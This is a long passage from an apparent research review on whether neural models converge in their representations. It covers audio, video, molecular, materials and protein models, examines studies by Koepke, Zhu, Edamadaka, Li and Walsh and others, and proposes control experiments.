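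The two explanations are more compatible than they seem. Qwen3 never receives the image, so any correct visual detail it adds must come from its training. The prompt therefore does reveal something, but mostly knowledge of how things of that kind look, which may have little to do with the particular photograph. A test on captioned images fits this view. With the instruction to imagine seeing the scene, Qwen3-14B answered 67.1% of 2,334 yes-or-no questions correctly from captions alone, up from 64.8%, or about 55 more questions. In the published example, it correctly guessed that a winter scene was a painting because it associated the description with the Dutch painter Hendrick Avercamp.

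### Several captions for one item

Researchers can also give the language model more text about each item. In *Dynamic Reflections*, Zhu, Han and colleagues (2025) used 1,024 short videos, each captioned by ten people, and joined each video's captions into one string for the language model. Alignment reached nearly 0.4 in some cases with several captions and several frames, compared with a best score of about 0.21 with one caption and one frame. Zhu and colleagues conclude that sparse test data caused much of the low alignment in the 2024 study.

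Joining captions adds information about the scene, but extra text can raise alignment even when it adds none. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) encoded the captions of COCO photographs separately and averaged the vectors. A language model paraphrased the five human captions to give up to 15 per photograph. Alignment, measured by how well one model's vectors predict the other's, kept rising until about ten captions. A paraphrase should add nothing new about the picture, so the later part of this rise probably comes from averaging out differences in wording.

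Averaging captions improved the prediction of caption vectors from image vectors, which makes sense because an image doesn't determine which words someone will use to describe it. In the other direction, averaging the vectors of several generated images per caption helped until about seven images. This is part of the test suggested earlier for distinguishing missing information from different organisation. The gain indicates that details specific to one image lower the score, but finding out how much of the gap remains would require a comparison with the same-modality ceiling.

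Something similar may happen with generated text. In the follow-up, mixing the vectors from three separate runs of the same prompt gave higher alignment than any one run.

### Comparing models under different prompts

The Qwen3 results suggest that a prompt does not help every model equally, so it can change the capability trend as well as raise the scores. In the smaller models, outputs without a cue resembled the SEE outputs even when the caption described a sound, while in larger models they moved closer to the HEAR outputs. A neutral prompt therefore works almost like a visual prompt for a small model but less so for a large one, and it may understate how well the large model could align with vision.

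Training to follow instructions could have a similar effect, because a bare caption is ordinary text for a base model but an odd request for a model trained to answer questions. Koepke and colleagues compared 55 language models of both kinds using a single protocol, which may have understated the alignment of the instruction-trained models. However, the newer base models also departed from the 2024 trend line.

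The trend could be rechecked with the best prompt for each model:

1. Fix a list of about ten prompts in advance, including the bare caption. Write each one both as an instruction and as a passage that a base model would naturally continue.
2. Run every prompt on every model with the same output lengths, and choose each model's best prompt and layer on one set of 1,024 pairs.
3. Score the chosen combination on a different set of the same size, next to the score for the bare caption and the median over all prompts.
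4. Have every model also read one fixed set of generated descriptions, so that differences in writing don't count as differences in representation.

Wang and colleagues say that measuring alignment takes so much computation that a systematic search for prompts is difficult. For 55 models, ten prompts and 128 tokens per caption, one set of pairs would require generating about 72 million tokens, which is a lot for one experiment but feasible.

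Step 3 needs new pairs because the best of several noisy scores is too high on average. If ten prompts were equally good and their scores varied independently with a standard deviation of σ, the highest score would exceed the true score by about 1.54σ on average. Random word choice contributes little to σ. Across five runs in the follow-up, the standard deviation of mutual kNN averaged 0.0023, which would inflate the winning score by less than 0.004. The choice of captions also adds noise.

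Choosing each model's best prompt also favors models whose scores vary more between prompts, and testing on new pairs doesn't remove this effect because the differences between prompts are real. If a small and a large model both average 0.12 over ten prompts, with standard deviations between prompts of 0.005 and 0.02, their best prompts would score about 0.128 and 0.151. The large model would look more aligned only because its representations respond more to instructions.

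A best-prompt score measures how closely a language model's representation can match a vision model's when prompted, while the original convergence hypothesis is about the representations that training produces. If alignment rose with capability under the best prompt but not under the bare caption or the median prompt, stronger models would be easier to steer towards a vision model's representation without being closer to it by default.

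## Tests with audio and video models

Huh and colleagues stated their hypothesis for every kind of data, but most of the evidence comes from photographs and text. Sound and video test how far the hypothesis extends, because a recording of rain has no shape or colour, and a film shows the order of events, which a single photograph can't.

In an early test on sound, Ngo and Kim (2024) trained a linear map to match recordings of objects with a language model's vectors for the objects' names. The map often did better than chance on objects left out of its training, so the vectors must contain some information about how things sound. Later tests measure whether the same recordings are similar in both language models and audio models, and whether the match is closer for stronger language models.

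### Sound and text

Koepke and colleagues repeated their gallery experiment with 100,000 captioned recordings from the LAION-Audio collection. The audio encoder was Dasheng, which learns by filling in masked parts of recordings, and the language model was the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. As with images, agreement fell as the gallery grew when *k* was small and fixed, but stayed level when *k* was *n*/100.

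In a gallery of about 1,000 recordings, stronger language models aligned no better with the audio model Dasheng than weaker ones did. Stronger language models clearly align better with vision models in image galleries of that size, so the lack of a trend for audio can't be due to an overly fine measure.

Koepke and colleagues suggest that the audio captions are too terse. A strong language model can get little more than a weak one from a caption that mentions only a barking dog. The image results partly support this, since richer captions raised alignment and the capability trend was weakest on the short CC3M captions. But Wikipedia captions are also terse, and the language models in the 2024 study showed a clear trend on them, so either the audio captions are even less informative or something else contributes.

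The encoder is an obvious possible cause. If Dasheng's neighbours depended mainly on things that captions rarely mention, such as echo or background hiss, every language model would get a similar low score. There is some reason to expect encoders to differ, because Mashiah and colleagues also tested audio encoders, on clips from Clotho and AudioCaps, and conclude that the training objective affects alignment for sound as well as for images. Dasheng is not trained with the kind of objective they favour, which matches altered versions of one recording.

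Wang and colleagues found that larger language models aligned better with the audio encoder BEATs when given the "hear" prompt. Larger models also write better descriptions, so the text may also have affected the alignment.

The caption explanation could be checked in four steps:

1. Write new captions of several lengths for the same recordings. Clotho offers a cheaper start, because it has several human captions per clip that one can join.
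2. Compare two language models from different families on the old and new captions. Lower agreement on the old ones, as with the Wikipedia images, would confirm that they are a bottleneck.
3. Give every language model the same new captions and measure the capability trend again.
4. Repeat the measurement with at least one other audio encoder.

If the trend appeared in step 3, the captions would be the likely cause of the earlier flat result. If the result stayed flat in step 3 but the trend appeared with another encoder, the likely cause would be Dasheng. Human captions would be safer than generated ones, because the wording produced by a captioning model trained on pairs of sounds and texts could itself create the agreement.

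### More frames and more captions

Zhu and colleagues ran the fullest study of video, comparing 85 image and video models, counting variants, with 30 language models. Clips in their main dataset, VATEX, last about ten seconds. With one caption per clip and Gemma 2 as the language model, the best image model scored about 0.206 on a single frame. Averaging an image model's vectors over eight frames raised the best score to about 0.223. VideoMAEv2, which learns by filling in masked parts of video clips, scored highest among visual models trained without text.

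Zhu and colleagues fitted a formula to the scores for different numbers of frames *f* and captions *c*:

score = S − C₁ · f^(−α) − C₂ · c^(−β).

S is the score that a pair of models would approach with unlimited frames and captions. The two subtracted terms are the losses from having too few of each, and both shrink as *f* and *c* grow. The formula accounts for 98% of the variation in VideoMAEv2's scores and more than 99% in DINOv2's. The values below follow from the published fits.

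| Input | VideoMAEv2 | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 frame, 1 caption | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 16 frames, 1 caption | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 1 frame, 10 captions | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 16 frames, 10 captions | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Limit (S) | 0.41 | 0.37 |

Extra captions help both models about equally, while extra frames help VideoMAEv2 far more. Zhu and colleagues conclude that video models make better use of information over time. That may be true, but part of the gain probably arises because VideoMAEv2 was trained on clips of many frames, so a single frame is an unusual input for it. With 16 frames, its alignment is only about 0.02 higher than DINOv2's, even though averaging DINOv2's frames discards their order. Most of the measured alignment therefore doesn't seem to depend on motion.

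If the formula holds, neither pair would score much above 0.4, however many frames or captions were used. This extrapolates from at most ten captions. The score of two good video models on the same clips would also be a fairer reference than 1.

The amount of text also changes which visual models rank highest. Video models generally led with one caption per clip, but with all ten captions, several image models overtook many of them, in some cases when given only one frame.

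More captions can raise alignment without adding information. Each video in PVD, another collection, has one detailed caption. Zhu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro split each caption into ten short ones and told it to add nothing. Three of the short captions together gave higher alignment than the original, and the gain levelled off at about six. In their published example, about making a burger, nearly every short caption mentions the burger, and the remarks about how good the tutorial is are mostly left out. Splitting may have helped by giving more weight to the main subject.

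Balestriero and LeCun also found that averaging frames helps. On 1,000 MSR-VTT clips, mutual kNN between their separately trained image and text encoders rose from 0.148 with the middle frame alone to 0.167 with averaged frames. They then applied a rotation, fitted on photographs and their captions, to the clips without refitting it. With this rotation, the right clip ranked first for 16.5% of captions, compared with 31.2% for CLIP and 0.1% for random guessing. Much of what still images and text share evidently carries over to video, but neither encoder had learned anything about movement.

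### Whether the models agree about the order of events

Zhu and colleagues tested order directly with 180 synthetic videos in which two coloured shapes appear one after the other. Take the caption "A red circle appears after a blue circle". Three other captions use the same shapes and colours:

- "A blue circle appears after a red circle" has the same words but reverses the order of events.
- "A red circle appears before a blue circle" also reverses it.
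- "A blue circle appears before a red circle" describes the same order as the original.

At *k* = 3, many pairs of models agreed almost perfectly because both ranked these three related captions nearest. At *k* = 1 and *k* = 2 they often disagreed. The language models tended to rank the first caption nearest, although it means the opposite, and to place the other two equally far away. They were mostly sensitive to which words occurred, at least in the early layers that gave the highest alignment. A near-perfect score at *k* = 3 therefore does not show whether the models represent time in the same way.

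A second test used 512 real videos from the VideoComp benchmark. Zhu and colleagues replaced each caption with one that described the same events in the wrong order, then looked up its neighbours among the correct captions of other videos. Alignment at *k* = 5 fell only slightly. The drop was larger for models with higher alignment, which Zhu and colleagues read as a possible sign that these models represent order. But a higher score also has more room to fall. Expressing each drop as a share of the original score would show whether the better-aligned models are more sensitive to order.

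Alignment with text can still be a useful sign of a model's quality. Among video models trained without text, it correlated strongly with accuracy at recognising actions, and also with performance at estimating depth and camera position and at tracking whole objects. It correlated only weakly with performance at tracking individual points, which depends on very local detail that captions rarely mention.

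### Three reruns of the capability trend

Three of the reanalyses of image-text alignment also include a video test. All three tests use videos from PVD, so they are not fully independent.

| Study | Visual encoders | Effect of stronger language models |
|---|---|---|
| Gröger and colleagues | VideoMAE in four sizes | No trend in calibrated CKA; mutual kNN rises, but only with the two largest encoders |
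| You and colleagues | Three VideoMAE models; eight DINOv2 and CLIP models that see only the middle frame | Agreement about which videos are related generally rises; the rise flattens as the distances have to match more closely |
| Koepke and colleagues | VideoMAEv2 | Slight rise in mutual kNN |

The mutual kNN results agree reasonably well. A weak visual encoder seems to limit alignment no matter how good the language model is. This could also explain why Koepke and colleagues found only a slight slope with one encoder. They measured that slope in a gallery of about 1,000 videos. They used 100,000 videos to test the effect of gallery size, and the result was the same as for sound and images.

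The VideoMAE models in the main experiment by Gröger and colleagues had self-supervised training followed by further training on Kinetics, a collection of video clips labelled with human actions. An appendix compares them with versions that lack this further training. Training on the labels and using a larger encoder both raise neighbour agreement with language models.

A video model that learns to sort clips into categories such as playing the guitar will move guitar clips closer together, whatever the room or camera angle. Captions of those clips usually mention a guitar, so a language model groups them too. Part of the agreement between the two models then comes from the people who chose the labels, and the video model did not have to discover it in the footage. Labels don't always increase alignment, though. In the 2024 study, further training on ImageNet classes lowered CLIP's alignment,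 perhaps because CLIP had already learned from captions, which contain more information than class names.

Comparing an audio encoder such as BEATs with a copy trained further on sound labels would measure how much the labels add to alignment. Alignment that the encoder already has without the labels is better evidence for convergence.

Labels also complicate the size trend in the study by You and colleagues. Their base and large VideoMAE models had no Kinetics training, but the huge one did, so its higher alignment could come from its size or from the labels. Eight of their eleven visual encoders received a single frame, so 104 of the 143 model pairs in their "video-text" test compare a still image with a caption.

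### How far distances agree in video

You and colleagues used the video test mainly to check their claim that models share relations but not distances. They measured local agreement with mutual kNN. For global agreement, they connected all items in each model by the shortest possible network of links and counted the links that two models had in common. They then gave each shared neighbour or link a weight of

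e^(−|log(d₁/d₂)|/τ),

where d₁ and d₂ are the two models' distances for it after rescaling. A smaller τ makes the test stricter. At τ = 0.1, a 10% difference in distance reduces the weight to 0.39. At τ = 0.0001, a difference of a hundredth of a percent is enough to reduce it to 0.37.

All 143 pairs showed significant agreement before any weighting. At τ = 0.1, both the local and global measures kept 29% of their calibrated score, less than the 39% and 35% for photographs. At τ = 0.0001, 86.0% of the local alignments were still significant, compared with 46.9% of the global ones. You and colleagues take this to mean that the difference between local and global structure matters only under very strict requirements.

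Even that may be too strong. At the strictest setting, a larger share of the score remains globally (0.12%) than locally (0.06%). The global measure averages over only 1,023 links, compared with 10,240 neighbour entries for the local one, so the global score is noisier and less likely to reach significance. The gap between 86.0% and 46.9% could therefore reflect the number of comparisons rather than weaker global agreement. Repeating the local test with 1,023 randomly drawn neighbour entries would show whether it does.

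### Controls and comparisons that would help

Gallery size has the same effect for sound and video as for photographs, but this result comes from only one audio encoder, one video encoder and one language model, and Koepke and colleagues note the narrower scope. Repeating the same-modality control from the image experiments with two audio encoders or two video encoders would help to show whether the drop reflects a difference between modalities.

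Every test described here compares text with another kind of data, so the results depend on what people choose to write down. To avoid this, one could give the soundtrack of each video clip to an audio encoder and the silent frames to a vision encoder, neither trained on labels or captions, and compare which clips are neighbours in each encoder's representation. The two encoders would still receive different information, for example when a dog barks off screen.

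Speech would be a useful test because a recording and its transcript contain the same words, so missing information should matter much less than it does for a photograph and its caption. If sentence similarities in a speech encoder trained without transcripts still matched those in a language model poorly, terse captions could not be the explanation. The encoder might instead group recordings by speaker or tone of voice, and researchers could check for this by having the same person read every sentence.

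## Tests with models of molecules, materials and proteins

A caption omits most of what a photograph shows, which makes low vision-language scores hard to interpret. Models of molecules, materials and proteins allow a cleaner comparison. Chemists can describe a molecule by a string of characters or by the 3D coordinates of its atoms, and biologists can describe a protein by its sequence of amino acids or by its folded shape. Both descriptions refer to the same physical object, and nobody has to choose which details to mention. Researchers can also score a model objectively by comparing its predictions with a calculated quantity such as an energy. In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues similarly propose astronomy as a test because physical parameters of galaxies provide an outside standard.

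Most models in this section are interatomic potentials, which calculate the potential energy of a group of atoms from their positions. As *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) explains, the machine-learned versions approximate this energy from quantum-mechanical calculations. Protein language models learn from amino-acid sequences, usually by predicting hidden parts of them.

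Two interatomic potentials take the same coordinates as input and are trained to predict the same quantities, often on overlapping databases, so agreement between them is like agreement between two vision models. Comparing a model that takes strings with one that takes coordinates is closer to comparing a language model with a vision model.

### Fifty-nine models and four measures

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models on five datasets. These include 34 versions of interatomic potentials, three general language models with three kinds of prompt each, and a random baseline, so the 59 are not independent.

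From each dataset they drew 50,000 structures. They took every model's last hidden layer and, where a model gives one vector per atom, averaged over the atoms. They then used four measures:

- **CKNNA** with *k* = 25, the version of CKA restricted to near neighbours. If all neighbouring pairs had equal weight, it would equal mutual kNN.
- **Distance correlation**, a global measure that compares all pairwise distances.
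- **Intrinsic dimension**, the number of variables needed to describe a model's vectors.
- **Information imbalance**, which takes each item's nearest neighbour in one model and finds its rank in the other. The measure is twice the average rank divided by the number of items, so it is near 0 if the neighbours stay close and about 1 if the second model is unrelated.

Intrinsic dimension was about 5 for QM9, a collection of small organic molecules, about 8 for the crystals of sAlex, and about 10 for both OMat24 (crystals, many far from equilibrium) and OMol25 (larger molecules). Most models gave similar values on the same dataset. Edamadaka and colleagues interpret this as a sign of convergence, but the evidence is weak because two models' representations can have the same intrinsic dimension and still arrange the items completely differently.

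### Agreement within and across input types

On QM9, interatomic potentials agreed strongly with one another, as did models that read molecules as strings, mostly in SMILES notation (in which ethanol is CCO). Agreement between the two groups was lower but still exceeded the highest scores between vision and language models. The string model Molformer agreed particularly well with the Orb family of potentials.

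The molecular scores are not directly comparable with those for vision and language. They used 25 neighbours out of 50,000 molecules, or 0.05%, whereas the original vision-language scores used about 1% of the gallery. Using a smaller share lowers vision-language scores, so comparing the raw scores understates the molecular result. But the molecular models also had an easier task. SMILES gives the atoms and the bonds between them, and QM9 contains only molecules close to their lowest-energy shape, so the bonds largely determine the coordinates.

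The general language models' representations of SMILES strings aligned with those of the potentials about as well as the specialised string models' did, but their vectors were close to noise when the input was a list of atoms and coordinates, which contains more information about shape. Models can therefore fail to align even when their inputs describe the same object and contain enough information, if one of them can't interpret the format.

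Protein models agreed more. Sequence models and structure models scored nearly twice as high as the best cross-input pairs for small molecules.

The full version of *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* calls the models "highly aligned" across a wide range of chemical systems. The workshop version, which covers 49 models, calls the cross-input alignment "modest" for molecules and materials and "strong" only for proteins. The workshop version's description fits the QM9 results better.

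### Better predictions and closer agreement

To test whether stronger models are more alike, Edamadaka and colleagues measured how well the potentials predict the energies of 1,000 OMat24 crystals. The raw errors were not comparable, because the models had learned from quantum calculations with different reference energies. The researchers corrected for this in three steps:

1. Fit a linear formula that predicts a model's energies from the number of atoms of each element.
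2. Subtract the formula's predictions, which leaves the part of the energy due to how the atoms are arranged. Do the same for the true energies.
3. Take the average absolute difference between the two remainders.

Models with lower error had representations closer to those of UMA Medium, the best-performing model, which has 1.4 billion parameters.

Shared training data could produce much of this trend. UMA Medium was trained on OMat24, among other datasets, so a potential also trained on OMat24 should both predict OMat24 energies better and resemble UMA Medium more. Edamadaka and colleagues found that training data shaped representations of familiar materials more than architecture did. For example, an eSEN potential trained on OMat24 was closer to EqV2 potentials trained on the same dataset than to an eSEN potential trained on a different one.

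The trend within model families is better evidence because the models compared can share the same training data. As EqV2 models trained on OMat24 grew from 31 to 154 million parameters and their errors fell, their representations became more similar to those of UMA Medium. But there are only three sizes, and UMA Medium is larger than all of them, so the increase in similarity could reflect size as well as accuracy.

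The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 small molecules from QM9, using distance correlation instead of CKNNA. Better models again had representations closer to that of the best model, which in this test was a version of Orb-v3. The exception was MACE-OFF, which predicted QM9 energies well but had a dissimilar representation.

Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that MACE-OFF learned a solution that works for QM9 but transfers poorly. In support, Orb-v3 performs much better than MACE-OFF on GMTKN55, a more varied chemistry benchmark. Without evidence beyond low alignment, the argument would be circular, because every strong but dissimilar model would count as flawed. But MACE-OFF was also trained on molecules, using a different type of quantum calculation, while most of the other potentials were trained on crystals. This difference in training data could explain why MACE-OFF is dissimilar,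 even if nothing is wrong with what it learned.

### Agreement among models that perform poorly

OMol25 contains large molecules unlike the crystals on which most of the potentials were trained. The potentials made large errors on these molecules, yet their representations were more alike than on familiar crystals, as measured by both information imbalance and distance correlation. The representations also grouped by architecture instead of by training data. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that nearly all the models represent these molecules in a similar, incomplete way.

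On familiar crystals, the weak potentials' representations differed from one another, as Huh and colleagues found for weak vision models. On OMol25, the weak potentials predicted poorly but had similar representations. High global alignment therefore shows that models have learned the right structure only if their predictions are also good.

CKNNA instead showed less agreement on OMol25 than on the crystals. The two results are compatible. Suppose an item's nearest neighbour in one model ranks 250th of 50,000 in the other, on average. Information imbalance is then 2 · 250/50,000, or 0.01, which suggests that the models contain nearly identical information. Yet many of those neighbours would not be among the other model's 25 nearest. The models could agree on broad features of the molecules, such as size or composition, but disagree about which molecules are most alike.

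### The conflict over Orb-v3 and MACE

Li and Walsh (2025), in *Platonic representation of foundation machine learning interatomic potentials*, compared seven potentials and got a different result for two families, MACE and Orb-v3. MACE models are equivariant, which means their design guarantees that rotating a structure rotates the predicted forces with it and leaves the predicted energy unchanged. Orb-v3 models have no such guarantee. They come in a conservative version, which derives the forces from the energy, and a direct version, which predicts the forces separately.

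Edamadaka and colleagues found that conservative Orb-v3 models align strongly with MACE. They credit a training penalty that discourages the predicted energy from changing under rotation. Li and Walsh found almost no shared neighbours between either version of Orb-v3 and the equivariant models.

| | Edamadaka and colleagues | Li and Walsh |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative Orb-v3 and MACE | Strong alignment | Near-zero overlap |
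| Direct Orb-v3 and MACE | Weak alignment | Near-zero overlap |
| Measure | CKNNA | Shared neighbours divided by all distinct neighbours |
| *k* | 25 | Not stated |
| Items | 50,000 molecules | 282,847 atoms in 27,136 crystals |
| Vector for each item | Average over the molecule's atoms | Single atom, described by its similarity to 100 reference atoms |

The studies roughly agree about the direct version, so the conflict is mainly about the conservative one.

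Li and Walsh measure overlap by dividing the shared neighbours by all the distinct ones, which gives lower numbers than mutual kNN. Their highest score was below 0.38, which corresponds to sharing at most 55% of neighbours. The formula does not explain the scores near zero, however, because those would also be near zero under mutual kNN.

The choice of *k* is also unlikely to be the whole explanation. When Edamadaka and colleagues varied *k* from 2 to 2,500 on sAlex, scores rose with *k*, but the ranking of the model pairs hardly changed. That test used averaged vectors, so it doesn't show how much *k* matters for single atoms.

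The reference atoms may matter more. To compare models whose vectors have different numbers of dimensions, Li and Walsh replaced each atom's vector with its cosine similarities to 100 reference atoms, the same ones for every model. Once the original vectors are scaled to length 1, this is a linear map to 100 numbers. It stretches some directions and discards at least 156 of the 256 in Orb-v3, compared with at least 28 of the 128 in MACE. They also chose the reference atoms using the smallest MACE model, which may favour the MACE models. They report in their preprint that neighbour overlap was significantly higher in the original vectors, so the conversion lowered the scores. Shi and colleagues also list the conversion as a possible cause, although they consider it unclear which vectors Li and Walsh used for the overlap.

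### What averaging over atoms can hide

Averaging could account for much of the rest. Many crystals contain atoms in equivalent positions, whose surroundings differ only in orientation. Li and Walsh found that MACE gives such atoms identical vectors, while Orb-v3 does not. Rotating a whole crystal also changed the Orb-v3 vectors.

An invented example shows how this affects the scores. Three crystals each contain four oxygen atoms, whose surroundings face north, east, south and west. One model represents only the chemistry, with a value of 1, 2 or 4 depending on the crystal. Another appends two numbers for the direction: (0, 3) for north, (3, 0) for east, (0, −3) for south and (−3, 0) for west.

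- **Single atoms.** In the first model, an atom's nearest neighbour is another atom of the same crystal, at distance 0. In the second, atoms of the same crystal are at least 4.2 apart, and the nearest neighbour is an atom of another crystal that faces the same way. At *k* = 1, the overlap is 0.
- **Averages.** The four directions cancel, which leaves the values 1, 2 and 4 in both models. At *k* = 1, the overlap is 1.

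Both scores are correct, because the models represent the crystals similarly but the atoms within them differently. Real directions would cancel less completely, especially in an irregular molecule, where the result would depend more on the training penalty. That would fit the difference Edamadaka and colleagues found between the conservative and direct versions.

Li and Walsh also averaged over atoms in a separate comparison of one sodium-based oxide. The cosine similarity to the largest MACE model was 0.79 for direct Orb-v3, the same as for a MACE model trained on OMat24, and 0.54 for conservative Orb-v3. Averages can therefore be similar even when single atoms share almost no neighbours. But Edamadaka and colleagues found the opposite order for the two Orb-v3 versions, so averaging does not resolve the whole conflict. A comparison on one material is also not enough to rank the two versions.

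The data also differ. The strong alignment was found on small molecules, which are unlike the training data of potentials trained on crystals, and the near-zero overlap was found on crystals from the MP-20 dataset.

Shi and colleagues propose applying both measures to the same structures and vectors, with and without the reference atoms. It would also help to compare Orb-v3's features for each crystal with its features for a randomly rotated copy. If even these shared few single-atom neighbours, the near-zero overlap with MACE would mostly reflect orientation. *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials* (Chorna, Tisi and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how well one model's features can reconstruct another's. Two models could pass that test and still have different neighbours, which would mean they contain similar information but organise it differently.

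Li and Walsh conclude that the potentials share one geometry despite the low overlap. They base this on global similarity (three MACE models scored above 0.86 after the best rotation) and on all seven models grouping related elements, such as the halogens. In the university's article about the work, *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials*, Kakar presents the findings as support for the Platonic hypothesis. But Li and Walsh found global similarity with little local agreement, the reverse of what Gröger and colleagues found for vision and language.

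The agreement also weakens for finer differences. Li and Walsh subtracted the vector for one crystal form of titanium dioxide from the vector for another. The cosine similarity between this difference in the largest MACE model and in the other models was only 0.14 to 0.47. The potentials' representations match fairly well on a material's composition, but much less on how the same atoms are arranged.

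### Whether the performance trend would survive calibration

Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has recomputed the performance trend for potentials with calibrated scores. If the chance level rose with performance, part of the trend would be an artifact.

The risk seems smaller here than in the vision-language studies. Edamadaka and colleagues used one fixed layer, so the score is not inflated by taking the maximum over many layers. For mutual kNN with *k* = 25 and 1,000 items, chance is 25/999, or about 0.025, for every pair of models. Chance for CKNNA should be close to this if neighbouring pairs have similar weights. Distance correlation is at greater risk because it has the same form as CKA, with distances in place of inner products, and its chance level can differ between models. The QM9 trend therefore most needs checking. Randomly re-pairing the structures a few hundred times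 would be enough and require no new model runs.

### Relatives among the proteins

The high scores for proteins may also come from shared ancestry. Proteins that descend from a common ancestor, known as homologs, often have similar sequences and similar shapes. A sequence model can place them close together because their sequences are similar, and a structure model can do so because their shapes are similar. The two models then give these proteins the same neighbours, even if the sequence model has learned nothing about how a chain of amino acids folds.

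Shi and colleagues raise this concern because close relatives could fill a protein's list of only 25 neighbours among 50,000 proteins. The sample contains about a quarter of the Protein Data Bank's entries, which number a little over 200,000 and often include several for one protein. A protein with 100 other entries in the bank would therefore have about 25 near-copies in the sample, enough to fill its list. Even 15 close relatives would give a score of about 0.6 if both models ranked them first and agreed on no other neighbours.

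*PROTOCOL* (Cohn, Gumaste and colleagues, 2026) uses vectors from protein language models to find homologs, including distant ones whose sequences have little in common. It compares proteins amino acid by amino acid and outperforms methods that use a single vector for each protein. Averaged vectors like those in the alignment study may therefore capture distant relationships less well than close ones.

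When sequence and structure models both group related proteins together, they do agree about evolution, which a good protein model should represent. This is weak evidence that they have converged on the physics of folding, however, because a program that counts matching amino acids would also group close relatives.

Shi and colleagues propose comparing each model with a reference based only on sequence identity, the share of amino acids that match when two sequences are lined up. A full version of the control could work as follows:

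1. Find each protein's 25 nearest neighbours by sequence identity, and measure how many of them each model shares. This shows how much of a model's neighbourhood simple letter matching can predict.
2. Remove near-copies, then bar every protein's close relatives from its neighbour lists. Recompute the agreement between sequence and structure models on what remains.
3. Repeat step 2 without distant relatives. Sequence identity misses many of these, so this step needs family labels such as those in the SCOPe and Pfam databases, which Cohn and colleagues use as benchmarks.
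4. Pair each sequence with the structure of a relative instead of its own. The agreement that survives comes from the family and not from the individual protein. Weng and colleagues did the equivalent with captions of similar photographs.

The most informative proteins are those whose similarity in sequence does not match their similarity in structure. Yanai et al. (2026) note in *Contrastive learning unites sequence and structure in a global representation* that proteins with unrelated sequences can have similar structures, and that proteins with similar or even identical sequences can have radically different structures. If a sequence model placed proteins with unrelated sequences but the same structure close together, matching letters in their sequences could not explain it.

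Steenwyk's *Structure tokens sharpen the feature vocabulary of protein language models* found that 78% of the features learned by two protein models, ESM-2 and ESM-3, match, compared with 14.2% under random permutation. This rules out chance, but random permutation also breaks up protein families, so the comparison can't measure how much of the match depends on them. The same concern applies when *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* uses a structure model's vectors as the standard for how a general language model should arrange proteins.

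A similar problem arises with models of single cells, which learn from the activity of thousands of genes. In *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, Kendiukhov (2026) used an automated system to test 141 hypotheses about whether the geometry of two such models is biologically meaningful or an artifact of training. The counterpart to sequence identity would be similarity in raw gene activity for cell models, and the number of atoms of each element for molecules and crystals. Edamadaka and colleagues removed the information about atom counts from the energies before comparing performance, but not from the representations. Removing it from the representations too would show whether string models and potentials agree on more than chemical composition.
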